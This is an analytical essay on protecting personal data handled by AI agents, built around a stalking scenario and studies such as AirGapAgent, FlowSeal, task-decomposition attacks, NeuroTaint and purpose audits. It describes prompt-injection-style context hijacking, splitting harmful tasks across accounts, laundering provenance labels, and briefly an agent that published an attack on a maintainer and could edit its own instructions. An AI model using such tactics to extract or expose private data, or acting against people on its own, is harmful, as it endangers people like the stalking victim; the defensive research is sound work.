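Dana's former partner has three ways to mislead an agent. He can write to the reunion organizer's agent and give it a false reason for needing Dana's phone number. He can lie to his own agent about why he is looking for her. Or he can ask for harmless-looking parts of the task one at a time and put the results together himself. A defense against one of these often doesn't stop the others.

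### An outsider misleads the agent

When the former partner writes to the organizer's agent, the agent's user is honest and its task is accurately described, but the former partner is lying. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) studied this attack in *AirGapAgent* and called it context hijacking. The outsider adds something to a request, such as an invented emergency, to make sharing the information seem appropriate.

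They argue that a false description of the task is harder to resist than an attempt to extract a fixed secret. A model can always refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but most personal details are appropriate to share with somebody, so the attacker only has to describe a situation in which sharing would be right. An attacker can even use the theory of contextual integrity to work out which change in the situation would make sharing acceptable.

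In one experiment, agents received the profiles of 20 invented people and tasks such as booking a restaurant table. A third party then asked for personal details, including some that the task didn't justify sharing. An agent running Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of these unjustified details when the third party simply asked for them, but only 45.2% when the request came with a false context.

AirGapAgent divides the work between two models. Before any contact with the third party, one model reads the user's task and selects the data it requires. The other model holds the conversation and sees only that selection:

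selected data = select(task, all data)

answer = respond(question, task, selected data)

The outsider's question appears only in the second line. It may still fool the model that answers, but that model has little personal information to disclose. With this design, the agent withheld 97.2% of the details without an attack and 96.7% with one. In effect, AirGapAgent applies a purpose rule once, before it receives input from anyone with a reason to misrepresent the purpose.

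The models in that test are long obsolete, but both the advantage and the drawbacks come from the order of the steps. Some needs emerge only during a conversation, as when a doctor's office asks a reasonable question about the patient's habits. The agent then has to pass the question to the user, who must decide whether the outsider is honest. The selecting model also left out information the task needed, so the agent shared 88.7% of the appropriate details instead of 98.9%.

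The user also has to describe the task precisely. When the researchers told the agent only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, the share of details it protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For a user who wanted restaurant ideas, the share fell from 93.1% to 53.8%.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tested newer models in situations closer to Dana's. In one, a man's ex-wife tries to get his mental health diagnosis from another person's agent. The agent's instructions require it to respond to any request for information by checking who is asking, asking the man for his consent and waiting for his reply. Two earlier attacks extracted only 1.9% and 3.0% of the protected items from agents with these instructions.

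The new attacks worked because they didn't look like requests. One presented the disclosure as joint work on a shared document, so the agent never started the procedure. This attack extracted 52.2% of the protected items from an agent running DeepSeek-V3.2, 59.2% with GPT-4.1-mini and 61.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The DeepSeek agent had leaked only 31.8% under simpler instructions about consent, so the more elaborate procedure increased leakage.

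The paper's defense, FlowSeal, is software outside the model that intercepts everything the agent tries to write or share. When the destination is unfamiliar, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the protected records. That model doesn't see the conversation, so the attacker can't give it a false description of the task. Leakage fell to between 0.5% and 1.9%, depending on the model.

FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, nearly as many as the most useful of the other defenses, which completed 75.9%. But it often failed to share what it should have. In a test where the data subject would agree if asked, only 32.7% of the authorized disclosures went through, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defenses, and the agent asked for consent less often. All three models date from 2025 and were not the strongest even then, so a late-2026 agent might recognize more of these tricks,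 but I would not want Dana's safety to depend on that.

A true need can also make a false request convincing. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had models play two people in conversation, one with private information that the other wanted. In one scenario, a billing office needs a student's bank details to pay a refund, but a fellow student asks for them. All four models in the main comparison gave information to the rightful recipient every time, but each also gave it to the wrong person in some conversations where the need was real.

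The models were playing people, so this is indirect evidence about agents, but it shows a weakness in any rule that checks only the purpose. Paying the refund does require bank details, and that purpose is legitimate. The problem is the recipient, which contextual integrity checks separately. Making the holder more suspicious helps only partly. When Ebead and colleagues gave some characters memories of being skeptical, those characters were more reluctant to share, but some also refused people who were entitled to the information.

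Outsiders sometimes don't need a false explanation to get personal information. In *Agents of Chaos*, agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, and disclosed 124 email records in doing so. They refused only when a request looked overtly suspicious. One agent declined to arrange a meeting for a stranger but gave out the private email address of the person the stranger wanted to meet.

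### The user lies about the purpose

None of this helps when the former partner is the agent's own user. AirGapAgent assumes the user has described the task honestly, so it would select exactly the data needed for the reunion he invented. An intent certificate would authorize the search for the same reason.

Suppose agents receive 1,000 requests for someone's home address, and 20 come from people who mean harm. If the agents serve everybody, 2% of those served are hostile. Now suppose the agents serve only users who state an accepted purpose. Perhaps 60% of the 980 honest users do so. The others would rather not explain, explain badly, or have a good reason that isn't on the list. All 20 hostile users state an accepted purpose, because they have a strong incentive to find out which purposes are accepted.

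Asking about the purpose turns away 392 honest users but none of the hostile ones. The agents then serve 588 honest users and 20 hostile ones, so the hostile share rises to 3.3%.

Requiring proof works better. Suppose half of the honest users can supply it, for example with court papers, and 5% of the hostile ones can forge it. The agents then serve 490 honest users and one hostile user, so hostile users fall to 0.2% of those served. But the agents also refuse the other 490 honest users.

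Under a source rule, the agents serve all 1,000 requests if the register is a permitted source and none if it isn't.

| Rule | Honest users served | Honest users refused | Hostile users served | Hostile share of those served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source permitted | 980 | 0 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Accepted purpose stated | 588 | 392 | 20 | 3.3% |
| Proof of purpose required | 490 | 490 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Source forbidden | 0 | 980 | 0 | None served |

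These figures are invented, but the reasoning holds for others. The odds that a served user is hostile depend on the original odds and on how easily each group passes the test:

odds after = odds before × (share of hostile users who pass ÷ share of honest users who pass)

The original odds that a request is hostile are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Requiring a stated purpose multiplies those odds by 1 ÷ 0.6, which raises them. Requiring proof multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, which cuts them to a tenth. Any test that liars pass more easily than honest people will raise the hostile share, even if its list of accepted purposes looks sensible.

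A supporter of purpose rules could object that some hostile users won't lie, or will stop when an agent asks them a direct question. That is plausible, particularly for people acting in a sudden rage. If fewer than 60% of the hostile users gave an accepted purpose, asking the question would lower the hostile share. But the people who give up are probably less determined, and Dana has more to fear from those who persist.

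In this example, requiring proof turns away about 26 honest users for every hostile one it stops, which seems reasonable for home addresses and absurd for race results. Closing the register completely would stop the one remaining hostile user but would also turn away another 490 honest people. Proof also becomes less useful as it gets easier to forge. If a quarter of the hostile users could forge it, the agents would serve five of them, and 1% of the users served would be hostile.

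Proving their purpose would be harder for some people than for others. The person suing Dana has a case number that an agent might be able to look up, but someone planning a reunion has no official document to show. An agent can reduce this disadvantage by offering people without proof a more limited service, such as forwarding an invitation to her. Her former partner could also use this service to send her a message, which may frighten her, but he would not learn where she lives.

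### How models respond to reasons

The calculation assumes that stating a purpose makes agents more willing to help, but it makes some models less willing. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that four small open-weight models refused harmless requests more often when the requests included claims of authority that the models could not verify. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so it probably comes from uneven training rather than a judgment about lawyers. An honest professional who explains a request to such a model may do worse than one who gives no explanation.

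Some users get help without giving a reason. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded requests related to surveillance, some of them close to ordinary technical work, and got substantive help with 33. ChatGPT also helped with 40 of 55 requests that used a fictional setting, a claim of authority or a similar device. Because the two sets contained different requests, the results don't show how much the framing contributed, but they suggest that a user with bad intentions may often not need to lie.

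A model can also help with the stated purpose in a way that is of little use for a hidden one. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) includes one user who asked about doxxing (exposing someone's private details online) for an article and another who asked about tracking someone for a documentary. Both times, the model declined to explain the method and instead described the risks and how people can protect themselves. A real journalist could use much of that, but it would give a stalker very little help. This approach works less well when an honest user and a liar need the same fact, such as a person's address, which the honest user needs for serving court papers.

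### The task arrives in pieces

A user can also avoid stating the purpose by never presenting the whole task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built 253 harmful tasks for agents in a simulated workplace. One of the eight task categories is personal targeting, such as doxxing an employee or identifying a whistleblower, though nearly half of the tasks involve fraud or tampering with records. A model split each task into an average of six parts that looked harmless separately. The agents received one part at a time, with the conversation wiped in between.

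Six of the seven agents, including agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused between 88.3% and 96.4% of the tasks when shown each task whole. When the tasks were split into pieces, the same agents refused only 5.5% to 16.6% of them. They fully completed between 42.7% and 68.3% of the split tasks, compared with at most 2.8% of the whole ones. When a split task failed, it was usually because the agent made a mistake, not because it refused.

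Splitting a task into smaller requests weakens purpose rules more than source rules. Each part has an innocent purpose, so an agent that checks every request separately finds nothing wrong. A source rule that bars the agent from a mailbox covers every message in it, so asking for one line at a time doesn't help. If the sources are open and only a source rule applies, the user has no reason to split the task, because the rule already allows all of it.

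The obvious defense is to judge a user's requests together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that considering earlier requests consistently detected split tasks better than examining each request alone. Detection was still difficult, especially when the user mixed in harmless requests. A user can also spread the parts over several accounts or over agents from different companies.

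*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains why this is so hard to stop. If honest requests also come from new accounts that look like the attackers', the service has to treat both groups alike, so it cannot strengthen protection without blocking more honest users. The address calculation applies here too, but both groups pass the test equally often, so passing it doesn't improve the odds that a user is honest.

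The requests in Dana's case would be easy to split between two agents. Many people look up local race results or who owns a house, so someone who asked one agent for her Saturday route and another for her address would look like two ordinary users. To notice the pattern, a company would have to record whom each user has asked about and keep that record for months. It would then hold a sensitive file on its users and on everyone they had looked up.

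### Making private information look public

Lies about purpose don't affect an agent that follows a source rule, but people can also lie about sources. The crudest way is to republish the information. Suppose a company has a hacked customer list and wants its marketing agent to use it. If the agent may use anything on the open web, someone only has to post the list there. A narrower rule, under which the data subject or an official register must have published the information, makes this harder because the company would need fake pages that appear to belong to the people on the list.

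Summaries can have the same effect without any dishonesty. Suppose the organizer's agent reads Dana's email and writes her number into a planning note in a shared folder. A month later, someone else's agent reads the note, which comes from the organizer and omits Dana's request that her friends keep the number to themselves. Labels that stay with the data would carry that restriction into the note, but only within software that supports them, so the restriction would be lost if someone pasted the note into another company's app.

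An agent can reveal private information without writing any. In one attack from *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, the attacker asked the agent to tidy up a document that mixed true and false details about someone. The attacker could then tell which details were true from what the agent left in place. This extracted 75.6% of the protected items from the agent with the strict consent procedure, more than any other attack. FlowSeal reduced that to 2.3% because its checker compares the proposed change with the protected records instead of only looking for private text.

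Information can also lose its history when it passes through another agent. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) describes a related problem, "verification-status laundering", in which a claim that somebody has authorized an action moves along a chain of agents and loses the marker showing whether anyone verified it. The paper compares how readily nine models approve the same request with no such claim, with a claim whose marker is visible, with a claim whose marker has been lost, and with a verified claim. A fact about a person can lose its label in the same way, so the last agent in the chain can tell only that another agent supplied it.

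Reliable markers of origin can make a large difference. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested models that screen job applicants. An unauthorized user asked them to drop a required qualification for one candidate and shortlist that person. The models complied 65% of the time when the input didn't show where the instruction came from, but only 6% of the time when the system applied permissions based on the user's role. The experiment concerned the source of an instruction rather than a fact, but both depend on software to record the origin, because the text itself could misstate it.

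Developers still have to decide what an agent does with information that has no label. If it treats unlabeled information as public, an attacker can expose private information just by removing the label. If it treats unlabeled information as private, it will refuse to share a lot of ordinary material. FlowSeal's developers faced a similar choice about unfamiliar recipients. A version that blocked everything sent to them leaked 1.3% of protected items under the shared-document attack but completed no harmless tasks, partly because nobody in the simulation answered requests for permission. A version that let everything through completed 79.4% of the tasks but leaked 24.9% of the items.

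### What is cheapest to fake?

Each rule relies on some input that an adversary can alter more easily than the rest.

| Rule | Easiest input to falsify | What the adversary has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anything on the open web | Where a copy can be found | Post the information on an open page |
| Published by the person or a register | Who published it | Create a page that passes for the person's own |
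| Purpose rule | The declared purpose | Type a sentence |
| Contextual integrity | The requester's role, or a claim that the person consented | Type a sentence, or deceive whatever software checks identity |
| Limit on compilation | Where one task ends and another begins | Send several requests, perhaps from several accounts |

Stating a false purpose takes the least effort of these tactics, and it is the most useful to someone looking for a person because it can get them information they don't have. Posting information on an open page takes only a few minutes, but the adversary must already have the information. That helps a company that wants to use a stolen list or someone who wants to spread a secret, but it doesn't help a man who doesn't know where Dana lives.

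Contextual integrity does better than a purpose rule only if the agent can confirm the relevant facts from a source outside the conversation. An agent that accepts "I'm an old friend and she said it was fine" is taking the requester's word for the relationship and the consent, much as an agent following a purpose rule takes the requester's word for the purpose. If Dana has to confirm her consent from her own account, the former partner must break into that account or persuade her, and both are much harder than typing a false claim.

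## What an auditor can check afterwards

Suppose Dana's phone number turns up on a contact list for forty classmates, and she complains to a regulator. An auditor can only work from what the organizer's agent recorded when it made the list. How far the auditor can settle the complaint from those records depends on the rule the agent was supposed to follow.

### Tracing a fact to its source

Under a source rule, the auditor needs to find out where the number came from, working backwards from the contact list. The agent copied the number from a planning note, and it wrote the note after reading Dana's email, which isn't a permitted source. If the log contains each of these steps, the auditor can find the violation without asking what anyone intended.

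*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do. A full provenance log contains the user's instructions, the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls and their results, everything it wrote to or read from memory, and its messages to other agents. It also records how these items are connected.

The survey distinguishes between evidence that supports a conclusion and information that influenced it. This matters when the same fact appears in two places. Suppose an agent takes Dana's address from a private email it wasn't permitted to use, and the company later points out that the address is also in the property register. The register confirms the address, but the agent never opened it. An auditor who only checks whether a permitted source contains the fact would miss the violation.

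Wang and colleagues also found that few systems are reported to protect their logs from alteration. That may be tolerable when a company is debugging its own agent, but it is a serious weakness when a regulator is investigating, because the company that keeps the log may have a reason to edit it.

### Paraphrase and delay

Even with an accurate log, it can be hard to trace how an agent used personal information. Suppose Dana's forum post mentions that she starts treatment on Monday, and the agent tells the organizer that Dana probably won't feel up to a party next week. The two sentences share almost no words, so a text search wouldn't connect them. The agent might also save the fact in its memory and use it a month later, when the log of the original session no longer appears relevant.

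*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, a program published in April that looks for such connections after an agent has finished. It was built to trace text planted by attackers, but the same method could trace personal information. When the agent saves something to memory, NeuroTaint stores a label with it and restores the label when the agent retrieves the item in a later session.

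NeuroTaint checks every source that could have reached each outgoing message or other sensitive action. It looks first for an exact marker it added to the source, then for overlapping wording, then for similar meaning. It compares meaning both across the whole document and passage by passage, because a whole-document comparison can easily miss one relevant sentence in a long web page.

If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint uses a model to predict whether the agent would still have acted if the source had contained only neutral text. This is meant to catch influence that doesn't show in the agent's wording. For example, an agent that read about Dana's illness might book a ground-floor room for the reunion without mentioning why. The result is only a prediction, and the confidence score is the model's own estimate.

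Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks and compared it with a baseline modeled on FIDES, Microsoft's label-checking system. In half of the scenarios, information from a source was supposed to reach or influence a later action.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
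| Precision | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 | 0.928 | 0.522 |

Precision is the share of the program's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of real flows that it finds. F1 combines them into one number, which is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The baseline's F1 of 0.522 was worse than that of a program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios, which would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.667. This is partly because the baseline treats any path from a source to an action as strong evidence that information flowed along it. That is a sensible way to block risky actions but a poor way to find out what happened. The baseline also raised no alarms in four of the frameworks, which account for 40 of its 92 misses. The researchers designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint was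 built to detect.

Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved paraphrase or delayed use, mostly where an agent had reworded the information several times. Most of its false alarms came from outputs that merely resembled the source, or that the model could have produced from general knowledge. An auditor would have similar trouble tracing Dana's address if the agent had read it in both an email and the register, because the reply's wording would match both.

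False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use. NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in 8% of the scenarios with no real flow. Suppose an auditor scans 10,000 messages, and 100 of them contain information from a forbidden source. At the same error rates, NeuroTaint would find about 94 of these and wrongly flag about 790 others, so roughly one alarm in nine would be right. An auditor who starts with a complaint like Dana's has a much easier job, because they already have one suspicious message to trace.

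The main test used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly weak model, as the agent. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547. The stronger model probably prevented some of the flows, but the benchmark still counted them as flows to be found, so this figure may understate the share of actual flows that NeuroTaint detected. The results therefore don't show how well NeuroTaint would trace information through a current agent.

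Tracing also creates a privacy risk. To recognize a paraphrase, the auditor needs the original text, so the log has to keep everything the agent read, including Dana's forum post. A company that keeps full logs to prove it protected her therefore holds another copy of her medical information.

### What it means to act for a purpose

When an agent breaks a purpose rule, its log may look exactly like the log of an honest task. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a program that checks incomplete logs against privacy policies. The program can test some conditions itself, such as whether one event came before another, but it returns conditions about purposes and beliefs for someone to check by other means.

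*On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) proposes a way to check whether someone acted for a given purpose. Under its definition, an action is for a purpose if the person chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't see the plan, but can work out what someone pursuing the purpose as well as possible would have done, and compare that with the actions in the log.

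An auditor can model someone's choices as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of step-by-step decisions with uncertain results. The model includes the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the reward for each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In a purpose audit, the reward measures how well an action serves the purpose.

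The value of an action includes what it makes possible later:

value of action = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The number γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal plan picks the action with the highest value in every state.

The main example is a doctor who takes a patient's X-ray and sends it to his own private practice for analysis. The hospital allows this only for treatment, but the doctor also profits from it. The auditor's model assigns a value of 12 to a diagnosis. In the model, the X-ray is clear enough for an immediate diagnosis 90% of the time. Otherwise the doctor has to send it to the practice, where the analysis succeeds 80% of the time.

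If the X-ray was clear and the doctor sent it anyway, the referral only delayed the diagnosis. With γ at 0.9, diagnosing the patient at once is worth 12 and sending the X-ray first is worth 10.8. A doctor interested only in treatment wouldn't have sent it, so the auditor has found a violation. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best way to treat the patient, and the auditor can't tell whether the doctor sent it for the patient or for the money. Tschantz, Datta and Wing call this "tenable deniability".

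### The audit, step by step

The three researchers developed a shorter version of their audit algorithm in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012). It takes the auditor's model and the log, and reports that the logged behavior doesn't fit the purpose if it finds any of the following:

- The behavior is impossible in the model, for example because an action leads to a state it could never produce.
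- An action has a lower value than the best one available in that state.
- An action is redundant, meaning that the person could have stopped at that point and lost nothing.

The wording of the rule determines what an auditor can prove. If the hospital allows referrals only for treatment, a log that doesn't match a plan for treatment proves a violation, but a match doesn't prove compliance. If the hospital forbids referrals for profit, the auditor compares the log with a plan for making money. A mismatch then proves compliance, but a match doesn't prove a violation. An auditor can't prove from the actions alone that someone had the right motive under either rule.

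Tschantz and colleagues also ran an online survey to find out whether their definition matches ordinary usage, and analyzed 187 responses. Each person read four stories in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with a specialist, under a policy that permits this only for treatment. The case worker's goal was either to treat the patient or to save the hospital money, and the specialist either succeeded or failed.

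| Case worker's goal | Treatment succeeded | Treatment failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient | 97% said the policy was obeyed | 95% |
| Cut the hospital's costs | 24% | 17% |

Respondents mostly judged the plan, and the outcome made little difference. This counts against earlier software that treated an action as being for a purpose only if it advanced that purpose. But respondents were told the case worker's goal, which may have encouraged them to think about plans. An auditor has to infer that goal, so the survey supports the definition of purpose more than the method for detecting one.

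### Delivering a photo album to Dana

Suppose the reunion organizer asks an agent to have a photo album delivered to Dana, and there is time for only one attempt. A successful delivery earns a reward of 10. The agent can message her to ask where to send it, look up her address in the register, or message her and also search for her relatives. To keep the arithmetic simple, later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

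| Plan | Chance of success | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message Dana | 90% | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 |
| Look her up in the register | 70% | 1 | 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 |
| Message her and search for relatives | 90% | 3 | 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 |

An agent permitted to use personal information only for the delivery could message her, but it would fail the audit if it searched the register or looked for her relatives.

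If people answer such messages only half the time, messaging is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, and the register lookup becomes the only plan that fits. The verdict changes when the chance of an answer passes 70%, so two auditors could examine the same log and disagree because one thinks 65% of people reply to old classmates and the other thinks 75% do.

Another oddity of the new result is that an agent that politely messaged Dana would fail the audit, because it chose the less effective plan. The calculation includes the agent's effort but not the harm to Dana of having someone look her up. An auditor could include that harm, but would then be judging whether the lookup was justified as well as its purpose.

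Leaving out Dana's interests also makes the test too lenient about extra searches. If finding her relatives raised the chance of success from 90% to 91%, it would add 0.1 to the plan's value. The optimal plan would include any search whose effort reduced its value by less than that, and searches take an agent very little effort. So although the test rules out useless searches, it can require an agent to snoop for a slight benefit.

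An auditor also needs to know what had already failed when the agent opened the register. If there is time for a second attempt, the best plan is to message Dana and check the register only if she doesn't reply. This plan is worth 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 8.6, compared with 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.4 for trying the register first. So the lookup fits the purpose only after a message has gone unanswered.

A stalker can take advantage of this. Dana's former partner could ask for the same delivery and give the agent a phone number that doesn't work. When the message failed, the agent would look up her address. Every step would fit the purpose he declared, so his log would look the same as an honest organizer's.

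### When there are two purposes

The delivery model also assumes that the agent has only one aim. Tschantz and colleagues showed in 2011 why this matters, using the example of a traveler from Philadelphia who has a business meeting in New York and a lecture in Washington. Driving is cheaper than flying, but there isn't time to drive to both, so the traveler flies. The lecture alone doesn't explain the flight to Washington, because without the meeting the traveler would have driven there, and the meeting alone is no reason to go to Washington.

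Similarly, an agent may work for its user while its company wants data to improve the product. If the agent saves Dana's address after the delivery, the company can say this will make the next delivery easier. An auditor could check whether the agent would have saved the address for the delivery alone, but the travel example shows that this test can give strange results when purposes interact.

The 2011 paper concludes that organizations have good reason to ban conflicts of interest and divide sensitive tasks between people, because ulterior motives are so hard to prove. A hospital could forbid doctors to refer patients to their own practices, or require a second opinion first. It would lose some useful referrals, but an auditor could check whether doctors followed the rule without guessing at their motives.

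### Running the agent again

An auditor can put an AI agent back in the same situation and change one thing, which is impossible with a doctor. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) notes that earlier methods for testing whether a system uses a piece of information typically required access to the program, and some simulated it several times. The researchers wanted a method that would also work on people, whom an auditor can only observe.

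Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing. One advertisement is worth 9 when shown to a woman and 3 when shown to a man. A second has the opposite values, and a third is worth 7 for everyone. With equal numbers of men and women, a network that didn't know a visitor's gender would expect 6 from either of the first two, so it would choose the third. If the network shows someone one of the first two instead, the auditor can conclude that something is wrong.

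The network could get around this audit by making two versions of the neutral advertisement and showing one to women and the other to men. Each choice looks innocent by itself. Tschantz and colleagues suggest exposing the pattern by comparing how the network treats men and women.

An auditor can test whether a piece of personal information affected an agent's work by changing it and rerunning the task, which provides evidence that labels can't. Suppose an agent read a medical email before writing to a landlord. The auditor can replace the email with a mundane one and run the task again. If the two letters differ no more than letters from two identical runs would, the medical email probably had no effect.

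The auditor can also change the purpose. Suppose an agent looks up Dana's address in 18 of 20 runs when the task is to deliver an album, but in only one of 20 when the task is to text her a birthday greeting. The delivery is a good explanation for the lookups. If the agent instead looks up her address in 17 of the 20 birthday runs, it seems to look up everyone regardless of the task. These numbers are invented, but an auditor would need repeated runs because agents don't behave the same way every time.

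Reruns would have been useful in the case of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a software maintainer. Its operator denied telling it to attack anyone. An investigator with the same model and the original files could have checked how often the agent attacked a maintainer without being told to. But the agent could edit its own instructions, so the investigator would have needed the instructions it was using on the day of the attack.

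To rerun an agent's decision, an auditor needs the exact model, its instructions, the contents of its memory and copies of the pages it read, since the live pages may have changed. Companies also withdraw old models, so a regulator who takes two years to open a case may be unable to run the one the agent used.

An agent's written reasoning can help explain why it took a step, for example if, before opening the register, it wrote that it needed Dana's address for the courier. This evidence is becoming less reliable, according to late-2026 work by OpenAI (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*) and the UK AI Security Institute (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*).

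Reruns and written reasoning are both evidence about the agent. If the former partner told it that he was planning a reunion, it would have looked up the address for that reason, and every rerun would confirm this. The auditor still couldn't tell from the reruns whether he was telling the truth.

### What a regulator could demand

A regulator could require different records for each rule, and these would settle different questions.

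| Rule | Records to demand | What they could establish | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source rule | Everything the agent read, stored and sent, and the list of permitted sources | Whether a disclosed fact came from a permitted source | Whether the source had published it lawfully |
| Purpose rule | The purpose as declared before the task began, the agent's actions and the alternatives it had | Whether a step served the declared purpose | Whether the declared purpose was true |
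| Contextual integrity | Who sent and received the information, any proof of consent, and the norms the agent applied | Whether the flow matched those norms | Whether the norms were good, and whether an unrecorded promise applied |
| Limit on compilation | All requests about the same person, across sessions | Whether the agent combined facts it should have kept apart | Whether the user combined them elsewhere |

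Under a purpose rule, it matters when the purpose is recorded, because a company that writes it down after a complaint can choose one that fits the log. An intent certificate, which software creates from the user's request before the agent acts, would make this harder. European law already expects companies to specify their purposes by the time they collect data, but a much narrower record is useful for an audit, such as "deliver one album to Dana".

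The regulator would also need a model of the agent's alternatives. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that an auditor with enough authority could compel the organization to supply the model it used, then check whether the organization's actions were consistent with that model. This would expose a careless excuse, but a careful company would supply probabilities that favor what its agent did. The regulator would therefore need its own figures for things like how often people answer messages.

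Building a new model for every complaint would be slow, but an organization can also use the audit algorithm in advance to set simple rules. The 2012 paper considers a regional store of medical records that doctors may read only for treatment. A doctor with spare time could either read the record of someone who might become a patient or study general medical literature, which helps with every patient. When the chance of seeing a particular person was one in 10,000, reading that person's record fitted the purpose only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as studying did. An administrator could therefore tell doctors not to read a record unless they have a specific reason to expect the patient.

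A regulator could do the same for common agent tasks. After examining many deliveries, it might require agents to message the recipient first, wait a day, and give any address from the register only to the courier. An auditor could check all three requirements from the log without deciding what the user wanted. Tschantz and colleagues suggested in 2011 that the main use of purpose in practice may be to guide organizations in writing internal rules they can enforce.

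Under those rules, the former partner could still make up a delivery and give the agent a dead phone number. The agent would wait a day and pass Dana's address to the courier. If the agent had shown him the address instead, the log would contain that message, and an auditor could identify the violation even if the former partner never admitted why he wanted the address.
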